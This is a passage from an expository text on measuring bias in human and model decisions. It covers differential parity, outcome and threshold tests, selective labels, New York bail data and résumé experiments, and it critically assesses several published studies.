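average of (R₀ − R₁) ≈ [average R₀ over X₀ − average R₁ over X₁] + [average f over X₁ − average f over X₀]

The first bracket compares the recruiters' own averages, as relative statistical parity does, and gives a bias of only 0.3 in the example. The second corrects for differences between the two sets of applicants. Recruiter 1's female applicants were 0.5 points stronger than recruiter 0's on the model's scale but got the same average rating, so recruiter 0 must be more generous to women than the raw averages suggest.

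If applicants were assigned to recruiters at random, the second bracket would be close to zero in a large sample, and even a poor model would do little harm. The model matters more when the two sets of applicants differ, and it can correct only for differences that the recorded features capture. If recruiter 1's female applicants had better references and the references are not in the data, the comparison will overstate how favourable recruiter 1 is to women.

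The correction can also be too small if the model has memorised its training cases. It would then match recruiter 0's ratings of X₀ almost perfectly and seem to need no correction, but it could still underrate the women in X₁. An analyst can avoid this by measuring the model's error on some of recruiter 0's applicants who were not in the training data.

### Planted bias and ratings of faces

Yu and colleagues tried both bridges on two datasets in the 2023 version. The first was the Adult data on incomes from a US census. They altered its labels to favour or disadvantage people by sex, race or both, trained a logistic regression on the altered labels, and used each bridge to compare the altered labels with the originals. The second dataset, SCUT-FBP5500, has 5,500 photographs of faces, which the same 60 people rated for beauty from 1 to 5. They compared the first three raters with each other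 and with the average of all 60, using VGG16, the image model from the pilot study.

Here precision is the share of reported biases that were real, and recall the share of real biases reported:

| | Census: precision | Census: recall | Faces: precision | Faces: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased bridge | 95% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Biased bridge | 100% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The scoring rule made these results look better than they were, especially for the faces. Yu and colleagues calculated the true relative bias twice, once on the training cases and once on the test cases, and counted a result as correct if it matched either. In 10 of the 32 face comparisons, only one calculation showed a significant bias, so the method would have been scored as correct whether it reported that bias or none. Eight more compared a set of ratings with itself. In the remaining 14, both calculations showed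 a bias. The two calculations therefore never agreed that two different raters were free of relative bias, and the perfect precision shows mainly that the biased bridge reported no bias when it compared a set of ratings with itself.

The census results are stronger evidence because both calculations agreed in all 26 comparisons. The biased bridge found 20 of the 22 real differences and always got the direction right. The two it missed were very small differences between the sexes, side effects of changing labels by race. But only four comparisons had no real difference, so its precision here is also based on few chances for a false alarm.

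The biased bridge was much worse at measuring the size of a bias. It estimated a true d of 0.20 as 0.08, and one of −0.52 as −0.24. The unbiased bridge came closer, with 0.12 and −0.36. The estimates probably shrink because of the denominator of d, which is the spread of the differences between the two sets of labels. Altering some of the labels leaves most of them unchanged, so most of the true differences are zero and their spread is small. The bridges compare a predicted probability with a yes-or-no label, and these differ for almost everyone, so the spread is larger. The biased bridge also adds the spread of the model's errors on its training cases. If the two spreads are equal, this multiplies d by about 0.7 (1/√2), which is close to the ratio between the two bridges' results throughout the census data. An analyst who wants to know the size of a bias should therefore report the numerator,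 in percentage points or rating points.

Yu and colleagues also tested each model against the labels it was trained on. The logistic regression was often wrong about individuals, with an average error of 0.20 to 0.30, but it had no bias relative to its labels, which follows from the algebra of logistic regression. The image model's average error was only 0.01 to 0.04, yet it was biased relative to three of the four sets of ratings. For the first rater, d was −0.21 for sex and −0.40 for race. These values are large partly because the errors were so small, and d divides by their spread. Even so, a model can imitate a person very closely and still not have exactly the same bias, which is why the biased bridge includes a correction.

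### Error rates over repeated samples

The 2023 results came from a single run of each experiment. For the journal version, Yu and colleagues repeated the face experiment many times and required a d of at least 0.2 before counting a relative bias. On all 5,500 images, the first rater favoured women relative to the other two raters and the average, with d between 0.44 and 0.49. The first rater also showed a racial bias relative to the second rater and the average, with d of 0.24. The two versions contradict each other on which race the first rater favoured, Asian in one and white in the other, because they code race in opposite ways but report almost the same figures with the same sign.

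The researchers first drew 10,000 random halves of the images and compared raters on the same faces. Differential parity detected each real bias in at least 88 per cent of the samples and raised a false alarm in at most 4 per cent. Relative statistical parity detected the first rater's preference for women over the third rater's only about half the time. These samples came from the same images that defined the true answer, so the results varied less than they would with new faces.

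They then split the images in half at random 20 times, letting one rater's scores count for one half and another's for the other half:

| Method | False alarms | Real biases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased bridge | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| Biased bridge | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Relative statistical parity | 0% | 64.0% |

The biased bridge did better than this summary suggests. Its false alarm rates for the individual comparisons average 4.3 per cent, so the 9.5 per cent seems to be an arithmetic mistake. Its errors were also mostly near the cut-off. It detected every bias with a true d above 0.4 in all 20 splits, and those with a true d of 0.24 in 70 to 90 per cent of splits. Its most frequent false alarms, in 25 to 30 per cent of splits, were for pairs whose true d was about 0.13 to 0.15.

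The comparison makes relative statistical parity look worse than it should. Yu and colleagues attribute its misses to low statistical power, but its results on the full set of images were statistically significant for all five real biases. It missed three of them because d was only 0.10 to 0.19, below the cut-off of 0.2. Relative statistical parity divides by the spread of the ratings, which is wider than the spread of the differences, so a bias must be larger to reach the cut-off. A lower cut-off would have reduced the misses but might have raised some false alarms.

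### A PhD admissions committee

The journal version also applies differential parity to decisions with real consequences. Yu collected ratings from a computing PhD programme at the Rochester Institute of Technology, which had 148 applicants in 2022 and 174 in 2023. Each year five committee members independently rated every applicant from 1 to 7, then met to agree on a consensus rating. Four members served in both years, and a sixth person replaced the first member in 2023. The data excluded race and sex for privacy reasons, so the sensitive attribute was whether an applicant had a US degree.

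Within each year the members had rated the same people, so no model was needed to compare them. The clearest result was that the fourth member favoured applicants without a US degree relative to the consensus (d = 0.52 in 2022 and 0.45 in 2023). In 2022 the first member favoured US degrees relative to all four colleagues (d from 0.33 to 0.56) but did not differ significantly from the consensus. Yu and colleagues suggest that this member may have persuaded the others during the discussion. The consensus was indeed closer to the first member's ratings than to the third, fourth or fifth member's, though it was about equally close to the second's.

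All five members read the same recommendation letters and personal statements, so the absence of these documents from the data cannot by itself explain why the members disagreed. But they could have disagreed because they gave different weight to other criteria. For example, if the fourth member gave more weight to exam scores, and applicants without a US degree had higher scores, that member would seem biased against applicants with US degrees without considering where anyone had studied.

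Small numbers also limited what the committee could learn. In 2022, a d of 0.31 between two members exceeded the 0.2 cut-off for a relative bias but was not statistically significant. Failing to detect a bias between two members is therefore weak evidence that they agreed.

To compare the two years, Yu and colleagues trained a support vector regressor, a standard model for predicting numbers, on the 2022 ratings and used the biased bridge. They report four main findings:

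- The consensus ratings of the two years showed no relative bias (d of about 0).
- The first and sixth members, who never served together, did not differ significantly.
- The fifth member became more favourable to US degrees in 2023 (d of 0.38), the only significant change by a returning member.
- The fourth member's 2023 ratings differed from the 2022 consensus, so the committee could have warned this member before the 2023 discussion.

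The last finding is weaker than the direct comparison. The bridge gave a d of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.05, whereas the comparison within 2023 gave a d of 0.45. The p-values for comparisons between years also seem to come from one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. The comparison of the two consensus ratings has a p-value of 0.49 for a difference of almost zero, where a two-tailed test would give a value close to 1. If so, the two-tailed test that Yu and colleagues specify would give the fourth member a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant.

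The fifth member's change would still hold after that correction, but its cause is uncertain. All four returning members shifted towards US degrees, by 0.10 to 0.38. Applicants with US degrees may have had better letters in 2023, and the model had no data on letters. Better letters would explain why all four members shifted, but not why the fifth member shifted the most.

### Bias that every decision maker shares

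Four of the five members were the same in both years, so any preference they shared could have affected both consensus ratings equally. The two ratings could therefore agree without being of high quality. Yu and colleagues nevertheless treat the agreement as confirmation that both were of high quality, and therefore as a reason to use the consensus as the correct answer.

The test measures the difference between two biases. If one panel rates women b₀ points too low compared with men and another rates them b₁ points too low, the result depends only on b₁ − b₀, which is zero whenever the biases are equal. Two panels that both reject 40 per cent of qualified women and accept every qualified man would pass. A fair newcomer to a biased committee would fail, and would seem biased in favour of the group that the others mark down. The ratings cannot rule out that the fourth member of the PhD committee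 was the fair one, so Yu and colleagues' advice to warn that member assumes that the majority was right.

Yu and colleagues accept this objection. They warn that an organisation could justify its decisions by comparing them with a conveniently biased reference set, and say that someone outside the organisation should check that set.

In *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (2012), Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan studied 70 judges in Cook County, Illinois, where the court assigned felony cases at random. Random assignment gives every judge a similar mix of defendants, even in characteristics that the records do not show. If the racial gap in sentencing differs between judges by more than chance would produce, the difference must therefore come from the judges. To estimate the variation due to chance, the researchers simulated how much the gap would differ between judges if race affected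 every judge's sentencing in the same way.

The real variation in incarceration rates was larger. On average, judges jailed 51 per cent of African American defendants and 38 per cent of white defendants, and the gap was 18 percentage points wider for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. The 10-month difference in sentence lengths could have been due to chance. Some of the variation might have come from how judges treated drug crimes, but the racial gap also varied between judges in other cases.

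This is good evidence that race affected some judges' decisions. Abrams and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether some judges discriminated against African Americans, some against white people, or both. The method also could not detect discrimination that was equally strong in all 70 judges, because it measures only differences between them.

A reassuring result from Florida has the same limitation. Anwar and Fang, in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, tested whether state troopers of different races were prejudiced relative to each other when they searched vehicles. Troopers of different races searched differently, but the data gave no significant evidence of relative prejudice. Even if there was none, every group of troopers could have had the same prejudice.

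Comparisons are still useful when consistency matters. A university can check whether a new committee member treats a group differently from the previous year's committee, or whether two panels that split a pool of applicants apply the same standard. It can also compare a panel's decisions before and after a change, such as training or a new application form. If two people judge the same cases and their selection-rate gaps differ, at most one gap can be right, so a large difference is a good reason to re-examine the cases they disagreed on.

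A well-chosen reference can also make a comparison more informative. Yu and colleagues suggest that the college that wants to ignore sex and race could compare its admissions with a reference set of decisions made without regard to either. For instance, panel members could rate a random sample of applications with names and other clues to sex removed. If their ordinary ratings favoured men more than these ratings did, the likely reason would be that they knew the applicants' sex. The comparison would also reveal a bias that all the members shared, unless it worked through something left in the application, such as a career break.

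## The case for relying on outcomes and experiments

Many economists and statisticians who study discrimination would not accept a gap in a probe model as proof of bias. People act on unrecorded information, which can create a gap when their decisions are fair or hide one when they are biased. The alternatives are to look at how accepted cases turned out or to run an experiment.

### A licence missing from the file

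Suppose a company hiring drivers records only each applicant's sex, written test score and hiring decision. The interviewer also asks whether the applicant has a commercial driving licence, but does not record the answer. Among applicants with the same score, 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women have a licence. The interviewer ignores sex and accepts every applicant with a licence and no others. A model trained on the company's records will learn acceptance rates of 60 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women, a gap of 20 percentage points, and a flip test will show the same gap.

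With the licence rates reversed, 40 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women have a licence. This time the interviewer accepts every licensed man but only two-thirds of the licensed women. That is 40 per cent of each sex, so the model shows no gap even though the interviewer is biased.

The table adds a third interviewer, who is as biased as the second but sees equal shares of licensed men and women.

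| Interviewer | Men with a licence | Women with a licence | Licensed men accepted | Licensed women accepted | Gap in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 60% | 40% | All | All | 20 points |
| Biased | 40% | 60% | All | Two-thirds | 0 points |
| Biased | 60% | 60% | All | Two-thirds | 20 points |

The first and third interviewers leave identical records, in which 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women get the job. No algorithm can distinguish the two interviewers from these records, however many it has, because the records omit the only difference between them.

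The same problem arises in policing. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of evasiveness, which a police officer can see during a traffic stop but a researcher cannot. If evasive drivers are more likely to carry contraband, and evasiveness is more common in one group, comparing search rates might indicate discrimination where there is none.

### Controlling for too little or too much

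Recording more about each case reduces this problem, called omitted-variable bias, but can create the opposite one, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. He illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court found it unlawful for an employer to promote only workers with a high school diploma. Like the unnecessary degree in earlier examples, the diploma had little to do with how well anyone did the job, and requiring it excluded many Black employees. Controlling for whether workers had a diploma can hide that effect.

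It is often unclear which features to include. An applicant's postcode might be a stand-in for race, or it might contain legitimate information. Whether to include a feature depends on whether it predicts what the decision maker is supposed to care about, and decision labels alone cannot show that.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, therefore use outcomes to decide how much each feature should count. They tested their method, risk-adjusted regression, on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. After a stop, an officer may frisk someone suspected of carrying a weapon. The method has three steps:

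1. Train a model on the people whom officers frisked to predict who had a weapon, using every recorded feature, including race. Use it to estimate the risk for everyone.
2. Run a regression of the frisk decision on race and estimated risk alone.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if officers also acted on unrecorded information.

The second step fits the equation

log-odds of a frisk = θ_group + g(risk)

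where g is a flexible function and θ measures how much more often officers frisked one group than another at the same risk. A feature such as a "furtive movement" affects the comparison only as far as it helps to predict a weapon.

Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black pedestrians and 58 per cent of the Hispanic pedestrians. Without controls, the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. Controlling for all the recorded features in a regression lowered this ratio to 1.2, but adjusting for risk alone raised it to about 2. White pedestrians were frisked least often even though they were the most likely to have a weapon (an estimated 2.7 per cent, against 1.5 per cent of Black and 1.7 per cent of Hispanic pedestrians).

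This does not prove that officers treated people differently because of race. Jung and colleagues also simulated stops in which race had no direct effect on the decision to frisk, and the risk-adjusted odds of being frisked were still 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for minorities. The simulated officers responded to features that were more common among minorities but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. In the simulated data, the regression with all the features correctly found almost no unequal treatment, and the risk-adjusted regression correctly found an unjustified disparity.

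The first two steps do not solve the licence problem. The fair interviewer hires only people with licences, so a model of job performance would be trained only on licensed drivers and would predict the same performance for unlicensed applicants with the same score. Men and women would then seem equally qualified, and the interviewer would seem biased by 20 points.

The third step is meant to address this. Jung and colleagues suppose that officers noticed a yes-or-no factor missing from the data that could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even allowing for such a factor, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally risky white pedestrians. To check that tripling was a reasonable limit, the researchers deleted 20 important variables from their simulated data, and the resulting range of estimates still contained the true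 disparity.

A factor that triples the odds of acceptance is much weaker than the licence, which decides every case. Tripling the odds can raise an acceptance rate by at most 27 percentage points (from 37 to 63 per cent). If 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women had such a factor, it could explain a gap of only about 5 points. Assuming that no factor more than triples the odds may be reasonable for a brief encounter on the street, but an interviewer who talks to someone for an hour could easily learn something that affects the decision more.

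### The outcome test

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares the success of decisions instead of their frequency. If female borrowers repay their loans more often than male borrowers, the bank has probably held women to a higher standard. The researcher doesn't need to know what the loan officer knew. The inference is reversed for police searches. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers have probably searched that group on weaker evidence.

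The test works on the earlier hiring panel. If everyone's ability becomes clear after hiring, 80 per cent of the men and 86 per cent of the women the panel accepted will prove qualified, which correctly suggests that the panel held women to a higher bar.

The outcome test is less reliable in the licence example. If licensed men and women drive equally well, the test correctly finds no bias in a fair interviewer's decisions. But it also finds none when an interviewer rejects a third of the licensed women at random, because the remaining women drive no better than the men. The test can therefore miss arbitrary refusals, although it can detect a higher standard for one group.

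It can also find bias where there is none. A decision maker's standard determines what happens to marginal cases, the ones only just good enough to accept or suspicious enough to search. The outcome test compares averages, which also depend on the cases far above the standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate this with police officers who search every driver with at least a 10 per cent chance of carrying contraband:

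| | Low-risk drivers | High-risk drivers | Searches that find contraband |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| Black | 1% | 50% | 50% |

The officers apply the same standard to everyone and search only the high-risk drivers. The outcome test still suggests discrimination against Black drivers, because searches of them succeed less often.

### Estimating the standard itself

Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test directly estimates the standard officers use to decide whom to search. In their model, an officer judges the chance that a driver has contraband and searches if it is above a threshold, which can differ by race and police department. The model uses an average and a spread to describe how suspicious drivers in each group seem. Unrecorded information is not a problem in itself, because the officer's judgement already reflects anything the officer noticed.

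The test has to estimate three unknowns for each group in each department (the threshold, the average and the spread) from only two observed figures, the search rate and the share of searches that succeed. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that a driver's race shifts the average and the spread in the same way in every department, and they pool information across departments. They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

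| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test alone would suggest discrimination against all three minorities, but the estimated threshold for Asian drivers was close to that for white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 against 13 per cent), which suggests bias against white drivers under the outcome test. But the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6 against 9 per cent), which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think that more of the Black drivers may have had contraband in plain view, which would raise the success rate even if officers searched other Black drivers on weak evidence.

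The threshold test depends heavily on its model. Simoiu and colleagues themselves describe two hypothetical situations that have identical search and success rates but differ in which group faces the lower threshold. The test can distinguish the two situations only through its assumptions about how suspicion varies. Researchers have also used the method outside policing. For example, *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) applies it to racial inequality in access to COVID-19 tests.

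*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a simpler alternative that reports bias only when decision rates and outcomes both point to it. In lending, it reports bias against women if they get loans less often than men but repay them more often. Suppose the bank's bar for women is no higher than its bar for men. If women are the stronger group overall, they will get loans at least as often as men. If they are the weaker group, those who get loans will repay no more often than the men who do. Both signs of bias can therefore appear together only if the bar for women is higher.

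This proof requires one group to be consistently stronger than the other. The share of women among applicants with the same chance of repaying must either keep rising or keep falling as that chance increases. The condition can fail if one group is much easier to judge than the other. It held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police stops, and the test was nearly always right in simulations based on those data.

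Gaebler and Goel examined 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The combined test indicated discrimination in searches of Black people by 33 agencies and of Hispanic people by 32, and it was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested discrimination against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies. The combined test is more trustworthy, but it cannot measure how large the bias is, and an inconclusive result does not show that an agency is unbiased.

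### Outcomes that nobody observes

Outcomes are missing for rejected borrowers and for defendants who stayed in jail. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It makes the true positive rate gap impossible to calculate directly from outcomes, because nobody knows which of these people were deserving.

Selective labels can also reverse the direction of bias in a model. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, imagine judges who release Black defendants only if they are especially low-risk. A model trained to predict which released defendants miss court will then predict lower risk for Black defendants. If the judges also act on unrecorded information, the more they discriminate against Black defendants, the more its predictions will favour them. A probe model trained on the same court records would instead show a gap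 against Black defendants, because its labels are the judges' release decisions rather than outcomes.

In principle, an organisation could solve the problem by accepting some people at random and seeing how they did. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that such experiments raise ethical concerns and are rare.

### New York judges and their defendants

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull worked around selective labels without randomly releasing anyone. New York City assigns bail judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are matched to judges nearly at random. The study covers 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. A bail judge's legal task is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which they define as missing court or being arrested again before trial.

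As in the Cook County study, defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, so judges who share a court and shift see comparable defendants. Some judges release almost everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to what it would be if all defendants were released. Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. They estimated that 34.6 per cent of white defendants and 43.6 per cent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

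These estimates make it possible to compare defendants who would behave the same way. The last two rows of the table apply the study's formula to its citywide figures:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Share released who then committed misconduct, out of all defendants | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Share who would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among those who would not commit misconduct | 86% | 82% |
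| Release rate among those who would | 59% | 53% |

For example, judges released 56.3 per cent of white defendants with no misconduct afterwards (76.7 minus 20.4). Since 65.4 per cent of white defendants would have behaved well if released, the judges released 86 per cent of those who would have behaved well. This is a true positive rate, and the last row is a false positive rate. Random assignment made it possible to calculate both of the rates used in equalized odds for human decisions, without an expert panel to label the cases.

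Weighting the two gaps by how common misconduct is gives an average of about 4.7 points, compared with a raw gap of 7.2. After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of 6.8 points, or 62 per cent, to judges treating Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential differently. The rest reflects differences in risk. Two other ways of extending the trend raise the figure to 5.4 points. About 87 per cent of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

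Also controlling for criminal record and type of charge would have reduced the estimate by 0.7 points. Arnold and colleagues think this would control for too much, because a judge who relies on criminal records can pass on the effects of discriminatory policing.

A further model suggests that the disparity reflects both prejudice and statistical discrimination. Among defendants whom judges were only just willing to release, an estimated 65 per cent of white and 58 per cent of Black defendants would commit misconduct, which suggests that judges tolerated more risk from white defendants. Judges also engaged in statistical discrimination because average risk was higher among Black defendants. An outcome test, even one restricted to marginal cases, would miss this statistical discrimination.

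This is probably the best answer to the licence problem that records alone can provide, but few organisations could use it because it needs many decision makers, near-random assignment of cases to them, and an agreed, measurable aim. The method does not apply if different managers interview different kinds of applicant, or if nobody can say what makes a successful hire.

### Applications that differ only in the name

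An experiment can remove unrecorded information. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers invented applications that are identical except for a name that suggests a particular race or sex. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes the best-known one, which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered US job advertisements with matched résumés. Those with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal, the same benefit as eight more years of experience.

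The experiment identifies the effect of the name because the researchers write everything the employer sees. If a licence matters, they can give one to both applicants or to neither. Any systematic difference in callbacks must then come from the name or from what employers infer from it. If an employer assumes that Lakisha is less likely than Emily to have some qualification that neither résumé mentions, the experiment correctly includes that assumption in the effect it measures.

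What a name conveys is harder to determine. Some employers may not notice the name, in which case the true effect of race is larger than the measured effect. Others may read it as a sign of social class, or prefer familiar names. Bertrand and Mullainathan presented evidence against the last two explanations, but the debate has continued.

Other experiments use real people. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 trained testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships. The testers wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and followed the same script. Dealers' final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men than for white men. A journal can also randomly assign real papers to reviewers who do or do not see the authors' names, to measure how concealing identity affects actual authors.

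### How much unrecorded information could explain

Most organisations have neither random assignment nor an experiment, but they can still ask how large a gap unrecorded information could produce. Suppose an interviewer accepts a share q₁ of applicants with a licence and q₀ of those without, regardless of sex. If pₘ and p_w are the shares of men and women with a licence, the gap at a given test score is

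gap = (q₁ − q₀) × (pₘ − p_w)

Because the first bracket cannot exceed 1, the licence can explain a 20-point gap by itself only if it is at least 20 percentage points more common among men than among women with the same score. The company could check this by asking a sample of past applicants whether they had the licence.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) distinguishes three more general ways to set such limits:

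- **Worst-case bounds** allow the missing facts to take any possible value. In the bail data, the share of Black defendants who would commit misconduct could be anywhere from 23 per cent, if every detained defendant would have behaved well, to 54 per cent, if none would have. For white defendants the range is 20 to 44 per cent. These ranges are too wide to rule out that judges treated equally risky defendants alike.
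- **Instrument-based bounds** use something close to random, such as the assignment of judges. Using the misconduct rates of judges who release 90 per cent of defendants, Arnold and colleagues narrow the racial disparity to between 4 and 7 points.
- **Sensitivity bounds** assume a maximum strength for the hidden factor, as Jung and colleagues did when they allowed it to triple the odds.

Sensitivity bounds are the easiest to add to a probe model, but the analyst must assume a maximum strength for unmeasured confounding, and the data cannot show what it should be. Two methods from 2026 are meant to reduce the dependence on this assumption. Jun and Zincenko's *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) assumes that unrecorded information divides people into a limited number of hidden types. With few types, the range of possible answers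 is narrower than the worst case. Above a certain number, which the paper shows how to calculate, the range is as wide as a version of the worst-case bounds. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) derives bounds without requiring the analyst to choose a maximum strength, and these bounds also work for outcomes with no upper limit, such as earnings.

Both are general methods for estimating the effect of a treatment, such as a training course. To apply them to a hiring panel, an analyst would have to count sex or race as the treatment, and Jung and colleagues doubt that anyone can rigorously define the effect of a trait that a person can hardly change. However, *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) lists two earlier works, from 2019 and 2024, that used sensitivity analysis to check claims about fairness.

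### What experiments and outcomes leave out

Experiments cover only a small part of what organisations decide. Researchers can send invented résumés to employers, but they cannot test real bail hearings this way. Résumé experiments usually stop at the callback, so they do not measure bias in interviews, pay or promotion. They also cannot test past decisions, and sending a few applications to each employer reveals little about any one employer.

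Results from one setting may not hold in another. A 2016 survey of 30 résumé experiments in 15 countries found widespread discrimination against racial and ethnic minorities, though studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. But in a 2015 experiment on academic hiring in science and engineering, faculty preferred women to men by two to one. A university checking its own admissions panel for bias could not rely on either result.

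Matched applications can also understate bias. Bertrand and Mullainathan kept the neighbourhood the same within each pair, so bias against applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods would not have shown up as a racial difference.

Outcomes can be as biased as decisions. If the police are quicker to arrest Black defendants, the bail study overestimates their relative risk and underestimates discrimination by judges. The results were similar, though, when Arnold and colleagues counted only missed court dates. Rambachan and colleagues discuss a health algorithm that was supposed to find the sickest patients but predicted their medical costs instead, which led to large racial disparities in who received extra care. In hiring, the usual outcome is a performance rating, which may come from the same manager who made the hiring decision. Some judgements, such as an essay grade, have no later outcome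 to check.

The licence objection is also stronger for some decisions than for others, and strongest for interviews, court hearings and medical examinations. If recruiters screen applications on paper and the analyst has the complete documents, the recruiters have no interview in which to learn about a licence. A gap could still arise because the model overlooks details in the documents or because the recruiters count features that they ought not to, but not because the recruiters had information that the analyst lacked.

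Even where unrecorded information matters, a gap can show where to investigate. In the bail data, most of the judges with the largest raw gaps also had the largest disparities between equally risky defendants. In a simulation by Arnold and colleagues, closing the raw gaps of the worst fifth of judges reduced the average disparity by 45 per cent. This worked partly because near-random assignment gave the judges comparable defendants. In other settings, a probe model can help adjust for recorded differences between cases.

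A probe model can also suggest what an experiment should vary. Consider the earlier example of a panel that marks women down only if they have taken a career break. A standard résumé experiment would probably use applicants with unbroken careers and find nothing. If flip tests on a model of the panel's past decisions revealed the pattern, researchers could send matched applications with and without a career break, under men's and women's names. This would show whether unrecorded information had caused the pattern.

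## Which human biases pass into the model and which do not

A probe model can help plan an experiment only if it has learned the bias. To learn it, the bias must have changed the recorded decisions, the data must contain something that distinguishes the affected cases, and there must be enough of those cases. The table applies these conditions to ten kinds of human bias. It covers only comparisons of average scores, because applying a threshold to the scores can erase or exaggerate a gap.

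| Human bias | What the model learns | What would show it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher bar for one group | Lower scores for that group | Flip test | Leaving out the sensitive attribute |
| The same quality counts differently by group | A different weight for each group, if the model allows it | Flip test, reported separately for people with and without the quality | Effects that cancel out |
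| Reliance on a stand-in, such as postcode or school | The weight of the stand-in | Selection-rate gap | Controlling for the stand-in |
| Bias inside a recorded feature, such as a supervisor's rating | The weight of the rating | A separate test of the ratings | Controlling for the rating |
| Prejudice in a few decision makers | An average of everyone's habits | One model per decision maker | Pooling |
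| Inconsistent bias | A smaller average difference | Average scores | A threshold |
| Rare bias | Little or nothing | An experiment on the affected cases | Too few cases |
| Reaction to an unrecorded cue, such as an accent | A group difference, if the cue is commoner in one group | Flip test, which cannot identify the cause | A cue that is equally common in both groups |
| Bias in who reaches the decision maker | Nothing about the people who never got there | Records from the earlier stage | Records that start too late |
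| Fatigue, anchoring and similar biases | The effect of the trigger, if the data include it | Changing the trigger in a case | Missing data on the trigger |

### Biases that follow the group or a recorded feature

A higher bar for one group is the easiest bias for a model to learn. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) describe a person who tries to label cases accurately but is biased against a group. If bias is defined as unequal selection rates, then in their account it lowers the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for every member of the group. Halving the odds, for example, turns an 80 per cent chance of acceptance into 67 per cent and a 50 per cent chance into 33 per cent. A logistic regression can represent this with a single coefficient for the group, and a flip test will reveal it. Their method for correcting the labels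 assumes that fair labels would favour equal shares of each group, so if base rates differ, it will count a legitimate difference as bias.

A flip test can miss bias when decision-makers give a qualification different weight in different groups. Suppose a panel accepts 70 per cent of men with a degree from a famous university and 30 per cent of other men, but accepts 50 per cent of women whether or not they have such a degree. If half of each sex has the degree, the panel accepts 50 per cent of each sex. In a model trained on these decisions, changing "woman" to "man" raises the score of a woman with the degree by 20 points and lowers the score of a woman without it by 20, so the average change is zero. To see the bias, the analyst has to report the results separately for women with and without the degree.

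A flip test, which changes an applicant's group and checks whether the score changes, cannot detect reliance on a stand-in for the group. Suppose a company ignores race but accepts 60 per cent of applicants from one school and 30 per cent from another. If 80 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants went to the first school, and the rest went to the second, the company accepts 54 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants. The selection rates differ by 12 points, but changing only an applicant's race does not change the score.

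*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) points out that label bias depends on what the labels are supposed to measure, so the records cannot show whether those 12 points are bias. The model also cannot distinguish a manager who honestly values the school from one who uses it to keep Black applicants out.

A recorded feature can itself be biased. If a promotion committee relies entirely on supervisors' ratings, and supervisors underrate women, a flip test will correctly show that the committee ignores sex, even though women are still at a disadvantage. Measuring instruments can cause the same problem. Li and colleagues cite research in which pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model of doctors who relied on those readings would reproduce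 the flawed decisions without revealing the flaw. An analyst who suspects that a rating is biased can treat it as a decision label and train a second probe model to predict it from more objective features.

### Biases that affect only some people or cases

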